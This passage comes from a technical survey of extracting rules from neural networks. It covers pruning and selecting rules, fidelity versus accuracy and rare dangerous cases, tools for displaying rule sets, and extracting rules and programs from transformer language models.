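Quinlan reports that the final rules are usually simpler than the tree and more accurate on new cases. In Craven's tests, C4.5's rules were more accurate than its trees at recognising promoters (86.5% against 83.1%) but slightly less accurate on an English pronunciation task (79.9% against 80.9%). The pronunciation task still needed 234 rules on average after pruning. Craven and Shavlik also pruned conditions from rules they had extracted from networks, and found that the rules became easier to understand and more accurate on new cases.

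Pruning that scores rules against the correct labels favours accurate rules, even where the network is wrong. If the rules are meant to explain the network, pruning should score them against the network's answers instead.

Pruning can also make the rules from a decision tree harder to verify. As Craven notes, the pruned rules may overlap or leave some inputs uncovered, which a tree's paths never do, so C4.5 must order them and add a default class.

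### Coarser trees, less data and confidence ranking

Many extraction methods learn their rules with decision trees, so they can produce fewer rules by growing smaller trees, usually by raising the minimum number of examples a group must have before the tree may split it. This reduces the rule count most in methods that merge rules between layers, because the numbers of replacements for each condition multiply. If three conditions have 2, 3 and 3 replacements instead of 4, 5 and 6, a merge gives 18 rules instead of 120. But DeepRED and REM-D lost a lot of fidelity on MiniBooNE when the minimum was very high.

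A good minimum is hard to choose in advance. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that ECLAIRE needed considerable tuning for each task. They suggest setting the minimum between 0.001% and 0.01% of the examples, but on MAGIC this would be fewer than two examples, and their best result there used 50.

In another experiment, extracting rules from only half of the training examples roughly halved both the extraction time and the number of rules, and lowered fidelity by at most half a percentage point. If the same held on MAGIC, ECLAIRE would produce about 200 rules instead of 396.

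The saving is probably so large because trees keep splitting as long as their groups have enough examples, and with half the examples they run out about twice as soon. Much of the rule set's size therefore seems to depend on how much data the algorithm receives rather than on the network's complexity.

In another experiment, they ranked the rules for each hidden layer by confidence, an estimate of how often a rule is right when it applies, and dropped the lowest 25%. The results were similar to those with half the data. Confidence is often calculated as one minus the estimated error above, which puts rules with few examples at a disadvantage. A rule that is right in both of its cases has a confidence of 75%, while one that is right in 190 of 200 cases has 94.6%.

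### Measuring each rule's contribution

Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, compared three ways of deciding which rules to keep. They trained one network to recognise malignant breast tumours and another to predict diabetes. With PSyKE, a rule-extraction toolkit, they fitted a decision tree to each network's predictions, which gave 14 rules for tumours and 31 for diabetes. The tumour network was 94% accurate and its rules were 89% accurate. The diabetes network was 77% accurate and its rules were 72% accurate.

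Alsowail and colleagues first used ablation, which means removing a rule and measuring how much accuracy falls. Without rule 3, accuracy on tumours dropped from 89% to 36%, about the same as calling every tumour malignant. Without rule 13, it dropped to 65.5%. Removing any one of eight other rules barely changed accuracy, and removing rule 5, 7 or 14 raised it slightly. When they removed those three together, the remaining 11 rules were 92% accurate. For diabetes, removing a group of three left 28 rules with 73% accuracy.

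Removing one rule at a time can be misleading, because if two rules are duplicates, removing either changes nothing but removing both may do serious damage. The researchers therefore also tested pairs and triples, which made 14 + 91 + 364 = 469 tests for the tumour rules. The same procedure would need more than ten million tests for the 396 rules that ECLAIRE extracted on MAGIC. At three seconds per test, the time they report for running their final tumour rules, that would take about a year.

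The second method needs much less computation. It scores a rule by adding up the importance of the features it tests and dividing by the number of conditions. A feature's importance is how much it helps the decision tree separate the classes. Rule 1 for tumours had three conditions and a total importance of 0.892, so it scored 0.297, the highest of any rule. Rule 13 scored only 0.070, although removing it lowered accuracy by more than 23 percentage points.

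After checking some of the scores by ablation, Alsowail and colleagues kept five tumour rules that were 90% accurate. The 11 diabetes rules they chose this way reached only 66%, six percentage points below the full set. The score evidently isn't reliable on its own, since it doesn't measure how many patients a rule covers.

The third method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the rules are the players, and the winnings are the model's output. For n rules, the Shapley value of rule i is

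φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other rules, |S| is the number of rules in S, and v(S) is the model's output with only the rules in S. φᵢ is the average change in output from adding rule i when the rules are added one at a time in random order.

Suppose rules A and B are duplicates that both approve a certain applicant, and rule C doesn't apply to her. The output is 1 if A or B is present and 0 otherwise. Rule A changes the output from 0 to 1 only if it is added before B, which happens in half of all orders, so its Shapley value is 1/2. Rule B also gets 1/2, and rule C gets 0. Ablation would give all three rules 0. But the Shapley values don't show that either A or B would be enough without the other.

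Alsowail and colleagues calculated these values for each patient, averaged their sizes across patients, and kept the highest-ranked rules. This left four tumour rules with 92% accuracy and eight diabetes rules with 73% accuracy. Both sets were as accurate as the much larger ones from ablation. But the values measure how strongly a rule affects the output, whether or not the output is right, so a rule that often applies and is often wrong can rank highly. Averaging also favours rules that apply to many patients over those that are decisive for a few.

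### Problems with the evidence

Alsowail and colleagues seem to have used the test set to select rules. Their published accuracies for tumours match fractions of 171, which is 30% of the 569 cases in the data, and they describe only a training set and a test set. Rules 14, 5 and 7, which they call harmful, would then have reduced the number of correct diagnoses by one, two and three respectively. The improvement from 89% to 92% amounts to five or six patients. Among 469 variants tried on the same patients, some would probably look better by chance.

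Some of the harm may also come from how the rules were converted. Complete paths through a decision tree can't conflict. But rules 13 and 14 have one condition each, on different features, so they can't both be complete paths through the same tree. Perhaps the toolkit produced an ordered list, in which later rules need fewer conditions, and the final model didn't use the order. In that case, removing rules partly repaired damage from the conversion.

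The paper defines fidelity but reports no value for it, before or after the selection, which is a bigger gap for anyone who wants to understand the networks. The reported accuracies put only loose limits on fidelity. The tumour network is wrong in 6% of cases and the four rules in 8%, so they could agree on 86% to 98% of cases. For diabetes, the range is 50% to 96%.

The starting sets were also small, mainly because the decision trees had kept them short. Most people could read 14 rules in a few minutes, and 31 is fewer than the 50 that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues consider easy to inspect. These experiments don't show whether the same selection would work on hundreds of overlapping rules, where testing groups of rules takes far more computation and the selection could miss more interactions.

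### Higher accuracy with lower fidelity

Suppose a bank extracts rules from its loan network and tests them on 1,000 past applicants. The rules match the network's decision for 980 applicants and give the correct answer for 900. One rule is IF income ≥ $80,000 AND debt ≥ $50,000 THEN approve. It covers 30 applicants whom no other rule covers. The network approved all 30, but 25 of them should not have received a loan.

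If the bank deletes this rule, the default refuses all 30. The rules then classify 25 of them correctly instead of five, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. But they no longer match the network on any of the 30, so fidelity falls from 98% to 95%.

Ablation based on accuracy would delete this rule as harmful. That is sensible if the rules will replace the network. If the network stays in use, however, the bank has lost the one rule that showed it approving people with large debts. The same fidelity–accuracy dilemma appears on a small scale in Lal and Mithal's contraception data, where deleting rules without support raised accuracy from 64.7% to 65.4% but lowered fidelity from 100% to 95.9%.

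### Rare and dangerous cases

Pruning can also do serious harm while barely changing either score. Suppose a hospital's network sorts emergency patients into "urgent" and "can wait", and one extracted rule is IF age < 3 months AND temperature ≥ 38°C THEN urgent. Fever in a baby that young can be a sign of a dangerous infection. The rule covers 12 of 10,000 patients, is right about all of them, and is the only rule that covers them. Deleting it would give those 12 babies the default label, "can wait", but would change the classification of only 0.12% of patients.

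Deleting the rule lowers accuracy and fidelity by only 0.12 percentage points, yet the rule set now tells all 12 babies to wait. Every lossy method described above could delete it:

- Ablation finds a change of 0.0012. Alsowail and colleagues classed rules with a change of about 0.001 as redundant.
- The average Shapley value would also be only about 0.001.
- The rule's confidence is 13/14, or 92.9%. A rule that is right in 970 of 1,000 cases ranks higher, at 96.9%, although it has been wrong 30 times.
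- If a tree first splits off the patients under three months old and there are only 40 of them, a minimum of 50 examples per split stops it from separating the babies with a fever from the others.
- If the hospital extracts rules from a random tenth of its records, there is a 28% chance that none of the 12 babies is among them, and the rule has no support.

Weiss and Hirsh (2000), in *A Quantitative Study of Small Disjuncts*, studied rules that cover few examples in decision trees learned directly from 30 data sets. Such rules are often wrong. In a tree that predicted politicians' parties from their votes, 45 of the 50 leaves correctly classified fewer than ten training examples each. The leaves that correctly classified at most four accounted for 73% of the errors on test cases but only 5.1% of the correct answers. Pruning reduced the number of small leaves from 45 to seven and the error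 rate from 6.9% to 5.3%.

Across the 30 data sets, pruning lowered the average error rate from 18.4% to 17.5%, but it tended to raise the error rate on data sets where the errors were not concentrated in small leaves. Pruning can also make the larger rules less accurate, because they then cover the cases that the deleted rules covered. On data about horses with colic, the leaves with the most support, which together covered a tenth of the training examples, were wrong in 1.8% of test cases without pruning and 20.2% with it.

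Weiss and Hirsh also cite earlier findings that small rules often correspond to rare cases, and that a model without any small rules can't be highly accurate. Deleting small rules is therefore a reasonable way to reduce average error, but a poor one when a few rare errors matter more.

### Default rules

After rules have been deleted, any case that no remaining rule covers gets the default class. For the pronunciation task, Craven chose the class with the most training examples that no rule covered, which need not be the most common class overall. For promoters, he extracted rules only for the positive class and treated everything else as negative.

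A default output can make a rule set look much smaller. If the rules don't overlap, removing every rule that gives that output doesn't change any answer. But a reader can no longer distinguish between cases the network definitely rejects and cases whose rule was removed. In the pruned lists from NN2Rules, "negative" can mean either.

The hospital could make "urgent" the default. If the rules leave 500 of the 10,000 patients uncovered, including the 12 babies, all 500 would count as urgent, which may overwhelm the staff. The hospital could instead have no default and refer the 500 to a nurse. Coverage would be only 95%, but nobody would mistake a missing rule for a decision by the network. Alsowail and colleagues don't describe a default, so it's unclear how a patient who meets none of their four tumour rules would be classified.

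### Safeguards

Anyone pruning a rule set should use one dataset to choose the rules and another for the final test. If the aim is to explain the network, they should score the rules on both datasets by comparing the rules' answers with the network's.

An overall score can still hide a large loss of fidelity in a small group. Lal and Mithal found the problem with their car rules because they measured fidelity separately on the network's mistakes. The hospital could do the same for groups of patients at particular risk. When it deleted the rule for babies with a fever, overall fidelity fell by 0.12 points, but fidelity for those babies fell from 100% to zero. The groups have to be specific. Alsowail and colleagues report that the four tumour rules recognise benign and malignant tumours almost equally well. That comparison would reveal whether the rules had stopped recognising a whole class,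 but not whether they missed a rare type of tumour.

The selection can also weight errors by their seriousness. If telling a baby with a fever to wait counts as much as 100 ordinary disagreements, deleting the rule adds the equivalent of 1,200 disagreements instead of 12, and the algorithm is much less likely to delete it. However, the hospital has to know about the danger beforehand.

When real examples are scarce, the hospital can invent patient records and run the network on them. A thousand invented records of babies with a fever would show whether the network consistently classifies them as urgent, and would give the rule plenty of support. The records need to be realistic, since the network's outputs for impossible patients may not mean much.

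The deleted rules are also worth keeping. With an exact method like NN2Rules, the short list can disagree with the network only on cases that a deleted rule covers. People could read the 553 income rules while a program checked any important requirement against all 12,802.

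## Software for searching, grouping and displaying rules

When a rule set stays large, software can help people find the rules relevant to a particular question. It can filter rules by variable or output, sort them by coverage, group similar ones, or trace a decision to the rules behind it. One tool lets users explore 81,000 rules, starting with 80. But two of the main user tests used only 18 and 20 rules. A simple search can also make a rule set look safer than it is.

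### REMIX and PSyKE

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues released ECLAIRE as part of REMIX, an open-source library. REMIX takes a trained network and its training data, and extracts rules with ECLAIRE, DeepRED, REM-D, or C5.0 on the network's answers. The user can then open the rule set in a web browser, in four windows:

- charts of how many rules each class has, how long they are, and how often each variable and condition appears
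- a prediction window, where the user enters a case and sees which rules applied to it
- a tree of the whole rule set, which merges conditions that several rules share
- an editor that lists every rule and lets the user delete some of them

The prediction window is probably the most useful with a large rule set, since usually only a few rules apply to any one case. The editor is riskier, because deleting a rule that makes no sense can hide a fault in the network. Anyone who edits the rules should measure fidelity again.

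REMIX produced sets of 30 to 4,800 rules in the tests of ECLAIRE, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report no test of its display with users. The library also requires a Python version between 3.5 and 3.8. Python 3.8 stopped receiving security updates in October 2024, so the library seems out of date.

PSyKE, the toolkit that Alsowail and colleagues used on their two medical networks, gives several extraction algorithms a common interface, so a user can try another algorithm without rewriting the rest of a program. It takes a trained model and data and returns rules in a logic programming language. The rules may need converting before other software can read them. Alsowail and colleagues had to write a converter for the number formats and ranges. Their larger rule set had 31 rules, which is little evidence of how well PSyKE works with hundreds.

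PSyKE seems to be better maintained than REMIX. An undated entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, titled *PSyKE*, lists 353 releases in a little over four years, with the latest changes seven months old. Alsowail and colleagues presented their work with PSyKE in July 2026.

### Lining up the conditions

The simplest way to improve a list of rules is to turn it into a table with a column for each variable. A reader who wants to know what the rules do with high incomes can then scan the income column instead of looking through every rule for the word "income".

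In *Visualizing Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) compared four layouts of the same 18 rules: a text list, a table with the conditions in words, a table with small graphics instead of words, and a table with both. The rules came from diabetes data and had up to three conditions each. People in a pilot study had guessed the answers from what they knew about diabetes, so the researchers invented a disease and renamed the variables after minerals such as calcium and zinc.

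They recruited 338 people online and analysed the answers of 303, each of whom saw only one layout. There were two kinds of question:

- Estimating a prediction: what do most of the rules that match a person with high calcium predict?
- Characterising a prediction: among the rules that predict high risk, what is the most common value for magnesium?

With the text list, both kinds took around 40 seconds per question. The table shows how the other layouts compared with it.

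| Layout | Time, estimating | Time, characterising | Accuracy, estimating | Accuracy, characterising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns, words | −18.4 s | −7.4 s | +3 points | no change |
| Columns, graphics | −19.4 s | −11.5 s | +2 points | −2 points |
| Columns, both | −18.6 s | −9.9 s | +2 points | +1 point |

Columns nearly halved the time needed to answer the first kind of question. Adding graphics saved little further time on the first kind, but about four more seconds on the second. Accuracy was high with every layout. These time savings are large for such a simple change, and they fit the earlier finding that business students worked best with decision tables.

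Participants had to say what most matching rules predict, which is the rule set's prediction only if every rule has an equal vote. Yuan, Nov and Bertini also didn't test whether reading faster helped people understand the model better, or whether sorting and filtering would help further. A set of 400 rules, unlike one of 18, also doesn't fit on one screen.

### RuleMatrix

Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018) had already built RuleMatrix, an interactive tool with the same layout. It takes any trained classifier and its training data. It generates new examples that resemble the data, labels them with the classifier, and learns an ordered list of rules from the results. Generating more examples raised fidelity but made the list much longer. Ming and colleagues therefore suggest adding examples until fidelity is good enough or the list exceeds an acceptable length, such as 60 rules.

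The display shows each rule as a row and each variable as a column. Each cell contains a small chart of the variable's values in the data, with the rule's range shaded. To the left, a diagram shows how many cases each rule handles and how many pass on to the next, which makes the order of the rules easier to follow. To the right, each rule has a fidelity score and a bar showing where the original model was right or wrong.

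Users can hide rules with low coverage or confidence. RuleMatrix folds these into a single row, which the user can open again. Its demonstrations used coverage cut-offs of 1.4% and 2%. Either would hide the hospital rule for babies with a fever, which covers 0.12% of patients.

Filtering the data can reveal more than filtering the rules. Ming and colleagues extracted 22 rules from a network that predicts diabetes and saw that the network nearly always classified younger patients as healthy. They then selected 62 older patients without extreme measurements. The network correctly classified 79% of all the patients in the training data but only 56% of this group. Training new networks with extra copies of such cases raised average accuracy on test patients from 72.4% to 75.5%, or about six more correct answers out of 192.

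In a separate user test, nine people worked with 20 rules from a diabetes network. They had to match rules to descriptions, find the most reliable rule, and predict what the network would do with a given patient. They answered 120 of 126 questions correctly. The slowest task was finding which of several described rules was in the list, and two people asked for a search function. RuleMatrix can display more than 100 rules, but Ming and colleagues had checked its readability only with fewer than 60 rules. They write that it's unclear whether people could understand the model as a whole from a longer list.

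It's hard to tell whether anyone still maintains the tool. The page for its code, *rule matrix py*, says the code is under active development but warns that it may be incompatible with two packages it needs.

Popolin Neto and Paulovich introduced ExplainableMatrix in 2020 to adapt the layout to random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. It uses coloured rectangles to show the conditions for different classes. Yuan, Nov and Bertini describe it as extending the idea to larger rule sets.

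### Grouping rules into a tree

A table keeps the rules separate, even if many of them start with the same condition. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, organise rules into a tree so that a reader can start with a broad condition and then see how further conditions change the prediction. Their method needs only the training data and the model's outputs:

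1. Divide each numeric variable into a few ranges, by default low, medium and high.
2. Train a random forest, normally of 100 trees, to predict the model's outputs.
3. Follow each tree down from the top. As soon as a path meets the user's limits for coverage, fidelity and length, turn it into a rule and go no deeper.
4. Choose the rule that covers the most examples, then the one that covers the most of those remaining, and so on. Stop when no rule would add at least 0.5% of the examples that the rules can cover.
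5. Merge rules that begin with the same conditions into one tree.

Users can view the result in a program called SuRE. Columns again stand for variables, and each lower row adds one condition. The size of a node shows how many cases it covers, and shading shows where the original model was wrong. Users can filter rules by variable, value or prediction, and select several rules to see how much they overlap.

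The rule sets are small because steps 3 and 4 leave so much out. Across ten data sets, they averaged at most about 40 rules. Step 4 would discard the rule for babies with a fever, and nobody could recover it from the display. Coverage also dropped sharply when the researchers raised the minimum fidelity to 90%, which left parts of the model's behaviour without any rule.

In a usability test, 24 students with machine learning experience used the tree on credit data. All 24 could identify the rule that a marked node represented, and 22 found the node that covered the fewest loan applications. This shows that people can learn to read the display quickly. However, no group used a text list for comparison, and most questions were about single nodes, so the test doesn't show whether the tree helps people understand the whole model better.

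### Exploring 81,000 rules

*RuleExplorer* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) keeps every rule but displays only some of them at a time. It works on rules from a random forest or a similar collection of trees, and could handle a neural network if such a collection were first trained to imitate the network. The first screen shows a table of at most 80 rules. The tool assigns each hidden rule to the displayed rule with the most similar conditions, and users can select a displayed rule to see its neighbourhood, also at most 80 rules at a time. If 81,000 rules were spread evenly, each displayed rule would stand for about 1,000 others and users could reach any rule in two steps, but viewing all of them would still take thousands of steps.

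The 80 rules have to match the full set's predictions closely, but the selection also favours unusual rules. To find these, a simple statistical model estimates the probability p of each rule's output from its conditions, and the rule's anomaly score is 1 − p. If the conditions in a rule usually lead to refusal and p for approval is only 0.1, a rule that approves gets a score of 0.9. In tests on collections of 2,126 to 52,455 rules, the selected 80 agreed with the full set on 83.5% to 97.4% of test cases. (Li and colleagues write that earlier table displays don't filter rules, but RuleMatrix does.)

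A bank account manager and a data scientist tried the tool on 7,085 rules for credit card applications. Some rules rejected applicants with earlier defaults, and the manager wanted to know if there were exceptions. He opened the neighbourhood of these rules, and every rule displayed was also a rejection. He could have missed an exception, since the tool displays only a selection of rules and may assign an exception to another neighbourhood. Filtering for all approval rules that allow earlier defaults would have been safer.

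Sorting by anomaly score was more productive. The top rule approved young, single, unemployed applicants and covered one person, an 18-year-old with ten years of work experience, whom the manager thought the bank should have rejected. Among the 20 most unusual rules, he and the data scientist traced two to wrong labels in the training data and 16 to misleading correlations. Correcting the data in two rounds raised the model's accuracy from 83.6% to 88.6%. This figure deserves some caution because about two thirds of the test cases were artificial and labelled by the same two people, so the new model may partly have learned to reproduce the manager's judgements.

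A dangerous rule can also be ordinary by this measure. If many rules classify patients with a high temperature as urgent, the rule for babies with a fever is not unusual and may not be among the first 80. It stays in the rule set, though, where a search can find it.

The 81,000 rules came from a model that predicts stock prices, and choosing the first 80 took three to four hours. A trader used the display to find misleading and redundant variables, and changing them raised accuracy from 56.3% to 59.2%. In interviews, six experts were generally satisfied with the tool, but all six had helped set its requirements. Li and colleagues leave a comparison with other tools to future work.

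### One question for 400 rules

Suppose ECLAIRE extracts 400 rules from a bank's loan network, about as many as it extracted on MAGIC. The rules have equal votes, and the default is "refuse". A reviewer wants to know whether anyone with debts of $50,000 or more and less than two years in their job can get a loan.

She first searches for approval rules that mention both high debts and a short time in the job, and finds none. Such applicants can still be approved, because a rule applies to every value of a variable it doesn't mention. For example, the rule IF income ≥ $80,000 AND owns a home THEN approve covers homeowners with that income even if they have high debts and a new job.

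The right search removes only the rules that exclude such people:

| Filter | Rules left |
|---|---|
| All rules | 400 |
| Keep rules that approve | 170 |
| Remove rules that require debts below $50,000 | 110 |
| Remove rules that require at least two years in the job | 35 |

A reader can get through 35 approval rules in about six minutes, and sorting them by coverage puts the rules that affect the most people first. But refusal rules may outvote any of the 35, so the reader still doesn't know whether an applicant who matches one of them can get a loan.

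Tracing individual cases can show that the rules approve some applicants with high debt and a short time in the job, but it can't show that they approve none. She enters an applicant with $60,000 of debt, one year in the job and an income of $90,000. Four approval rules and six refusal rules apply, so the answer is "refuse". When she raises the income to $150,000, five approval rules and three refusal rules apply, and the answer is "approve". If the network also approves this applicant, she has found a fault in the network itself. But if she had tried 20 applicants and the rules had refused them all, they might still have approved the 21st. To rule that out, a program would have to check every way the rules can overlap.

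She also wants to know whether the rules leave out a dangerous combination, such as large debts, a new job and no income. She removes every rule that excludes it, whether the rule approves or refuses. If nothing is left, no rule covers the combination and the default decides. If 12 rules are left, each covers some applicants with the combination, but filtering doesn't show whether the 12 together cover all of them. For example, if some rules apply only to homeowners and the rest only to people with a guarantor, no rule covers a tenant without a guarantor.

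The user also has to think of a combination of values before she can search for it. With 20 variables, each divided into low, medium and high, there are 30,780 combinations of values for three variables. A program could search for all of them and list those that no rule covers, but the list wouldn't show what the network does in those cases. To find that out, she has to run examples through the network or use a verifier.

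### Checking a written summary

A language model could also group the 400 rules under headings or summarise them in a paragraph. The summary is another approximation, so it needs its own fidelity test. One test is to give people only the summary and a set of cases, ask them what the rules would decide, and count how often they are right. The cases should include rare groups, because a short summary is likely to leave out exceptions.

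General statements in a summary are easier to check. To check that applicants with large debts never get a loan, for example, a program can look for approval rules that allow large debts and test whether they can win the vote. Even a faithful summary of the rules may describe the network badly, because the summary's errors can add to those of the rules.

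## Rule extraction from language models

Researchers have extracted rules and short programs from parts of language models with up to three billion weights. They have produced readable programs for whole models only when the models were tiny and had learned one simple task, such as sorting a list. For larger models, the most detailed descriptions each cover a single prompt, and even these need heavy pruning before anyone can read them.

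### What changes with text

A loan network has a fixed list of inputs, but a language model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program treating the model as a black box may have to try every sequence to prove that a property always holds.

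Useful rules for language models also need conditions that describe patterns occurring anywhere in the text, because a condition like "token 7 is 'speaks'" stops working if someone adds a word at the start. Hidden units make poor variables for these rules because they often mix several concepts. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as a Canadian city.

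Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Feed-forward layers process each token separately. Attention layers move information between tokens, using several attention heads in parallel. For each token, a head takes a weighted average of information from that token and the earlier ones. Most extracted rules describe a feature in the output of one head.

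### Rules for one attention head

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extracted rules from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads. They describe three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when the current token follows a certain earlier token, with any text in between. For example, "speaks" after the name of a Canadian city promotes "English".
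- An absence rule suppresses a feature. If the city is Montreal, "speaks" should not promote "English".
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs, or on whether one thing occurs more often than another.

These examples are illustrations, but the researchers found all three kinds in the model's first layer. One feature becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier. Another becomes active at "com" after "://", as in a web address, unless "twitter" also appears. A third tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

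The exception for "twitter" arises because tokens compete for a head's attention. At "com", the attention score is 0.097 for "twitter" and 0.079 for "://". The value score, which measures how much a token promotes the feature once the head attends to it, is 0.119 for "://" but −0.007 for "twitter". So "twitter" draws attention away from the token that would activate the feature. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the feature would probably miss this exception.

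The input list has 24,576 features, so there are about 604 million possible pairs of an earlier and a current feature. For each output feature, the method keeps the 100 earlier features with the highest value scores. It then pairs each of these with the 100 current features that have the highest attention scores for it, which leaves 10,000 candidates. One way to rank the candidates is to multiply the two scores. "If" and "then" get 0.139 × 0.132 = 0.018, more than twice the result for the best pair with "Both". The other way is to use training examples to measure how strongly the output feature responds to a small change in each pair's attention score.

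Friedman and colleagues conclude that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. They report precision (the share of predicted activations that are real) and recall (the share of real activations that the rules predict) only in charts. Ranking by response gave higher recall with fewer rules, but lower precision. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules still fit them less well.

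The test was also lenient, because a rule only had to distinguish the texts that activated a feature most strongly from random texts that didn't activate it. Random text rarely contains "://", "com" and "twitter" together, so a rule that ignored the exception would seldom score lower. Yet more than a quarter of first-layer features have such an exception according to the paper's abstract, or more than a third according to its introduction, and the share rises in later layers.

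Each of the 144 heads has 2,048 output features, so at a hundred rules per feature, describing them all would take about 29 million rules. Reading these at ten seconds each would take more than nine years without a break. The rules would also leave out the feed-forward layers.

Some of this size is probably avoidable. One feature has separate rules for "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck", each followed by words such as "sober" or "cruise". A condition that covered any word for a vehicle could replace several of them. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) offers a language for writing such conditions, which can match an exact token, any form of a word, or a category of meaning. As with M-of-N rules, more expressive conditions shorten the list, but the reader also has to know which words the category includes.

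### Programs in place of rules

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had language models write a short Python program for each attention head. Given a sentence, the program predicts how the head will divide its attention. The resulting library contains 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, the largest being Llama-3B, though the abstract mentions fewer than 1,000 programs. It cost about $150 to produce. The researchers then matched each head with the best program in the library. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, that program had been written for a different head.

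Overlap measures how closely the predicted attention matches the real attention. It is the sum of the smaller of the two values for every pair of tokens, divided by the sum of the larger values. The main text gives average overlaps of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, but an appendix gives only 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama.

A program can have a 67% overlap with an attention head and still miss the only part of the head's attention that depends on what the sentence says. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token of the text and 20% to the subject of the sentence. A program that always gives 100% to the first token has an overlap of 0.8/1.2, or 67%. Many of the best-fitting programs for GPT-2 do attend mainly to the first token.

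A stronger test is to run the model with programs replacing some heads' attention. Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of the heads, starting with those the programs matched best. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. They could replace 30–40% of heads without significantly lowering scores on question-answering tests.

However, deleting the same heads affected those test scores almost as much as replacing them with programs, until about half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's were gone. When fewer heads are replaced, the scores therefore don't show that the programs capture anything useful. The programs also replace only the calculation of where each head attends, while the model's own weights still determine what information the head passes on.

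### Whole programs from tiny models

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted programs that describe a whole model from input to output. Their transformers had at most four layers with four heads each, and each learned a single task. The method has three steps:

1. Translate the transformer into a program in D-RASP, a small language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The translation is exact if a linear formula can replace the model's normalisation steps.
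2. Remove parts of the program that barely affect its output.
3. Where possible, replace the remaining tables of weights with simple named operations, such as "find the same token".

The first step makes the program enormous. A model that finds the most frequent character in a string became a program of 56 lines when it had one layer of four heads, and 16,201,616 lines when it had four such layers.

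Both figures result from how quickly the number of variables grows. The program starts with two variables, the tokens and their positions. Each layer keeps every existing variable and adds a version from each of its four heads, so one variable becomes five. The layer then adds a processed version of each of those five, which makes the total growth tenfold per layer. By the fourth layer there are 2,000 variables, and each head needs a line for every pair of them. That is four million lines per head, so the layer's four heads account for 16 million.

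Pruning reduced both programs to the same three lines, which count how often each character has occurred and output the most frequent. Practically all of the 16 million lines were therefore avoidable, even though the translation was exact. (Merged rules multiply with depth in much the same way in small feedforward networks.)

Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the model on at least 90% of inputs. This is a strict standard for tasks with long answers, because the program and model must agree at every position that counted in training. Success depended on whether the model still worked on inputs longer than those in its training data. The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where a model passed this test, and on nine of the 14 artificial languages. It failed on all six tasks and languages where no model passed.

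A program's line count can understate how much there is to read. One four-line program checks brackets nested up to four deep. Its lines amount to sensible rules: allow an opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the text if none are open. But one line contains an unexplained function, and the researchers had to work out what it does from sample inputs.

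Earlier work with automata found a similar pattern. An automaton reads one token at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) recovered the correct small automaton whenever a transformer had learned its artificial language well. When the transformer had not, the method kept adding states until it ran out of time.

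Automata also have a minimum size for a given task, which can be huge. An automaton that checks two kinds of brackets nested up to ten deep needs at least 2,047 states, because it has to track which kinds are open and in what order. At a depth of 20, it needs more than two million. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) finds the same exponential growth for a broader class of grammars. N-gram rules, which predict the next token from the last few, typically grow exponentially too. A transformer avoids this growth by handling each level of nesting in a successive layer.

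Agarwal and colleagues propose a theoretical method for extracting a weighted automaton, which assigns a number, such as a probability, to every sequence, from a one-layer transformer. The method starts with a table of the model's outputs for every pair of sequences up to a chosen length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table would have about 6 × 10^18 entries, so the method isn't practical for an ordinary language model.

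*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) reports that some simple N-gram rule often predicts the same next token as a language model. But the method uses the model's prediction to pick the closest rule, so someone who had only the rules would not know which one to apply to a new text.

Changing the model before extraction helps with language models, as it does with smaller networks. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable programs from a specially designed "Discrete Transformer". *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports on models trained so that most weights are zero. In these models, the parts needed for a simple task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Neither method explains a model already in use.

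Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple program could describe a whole language model, because its training data are so varied. They suggest that a model might still contain short programs for particular tasks. Finding those programs seems a more realistic goal, since their method failed on small models that had not learned a general solution to even one task.

### Graphs for one prompt

Anthropic's circuit tracing explains how a model made a single prediction. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for a model's feed-forward layers, made of up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given prompt, they draw a graph with a node for each active feature at each token and an edge wherever one node directly affects another. One prompt introduces the "National Digital Analytics Group" and ends with "(N", the start of its acronym. In the graph,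 features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" promote features for their initials, which together lead to the output "DAG".

Only about a hundred features are active at each token, but even a short prompt can produce millions of edges in an attribution graph. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges, and reduces the share of the model's behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group related features by hand, such as three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. According to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), this can take one to two hours per graph.

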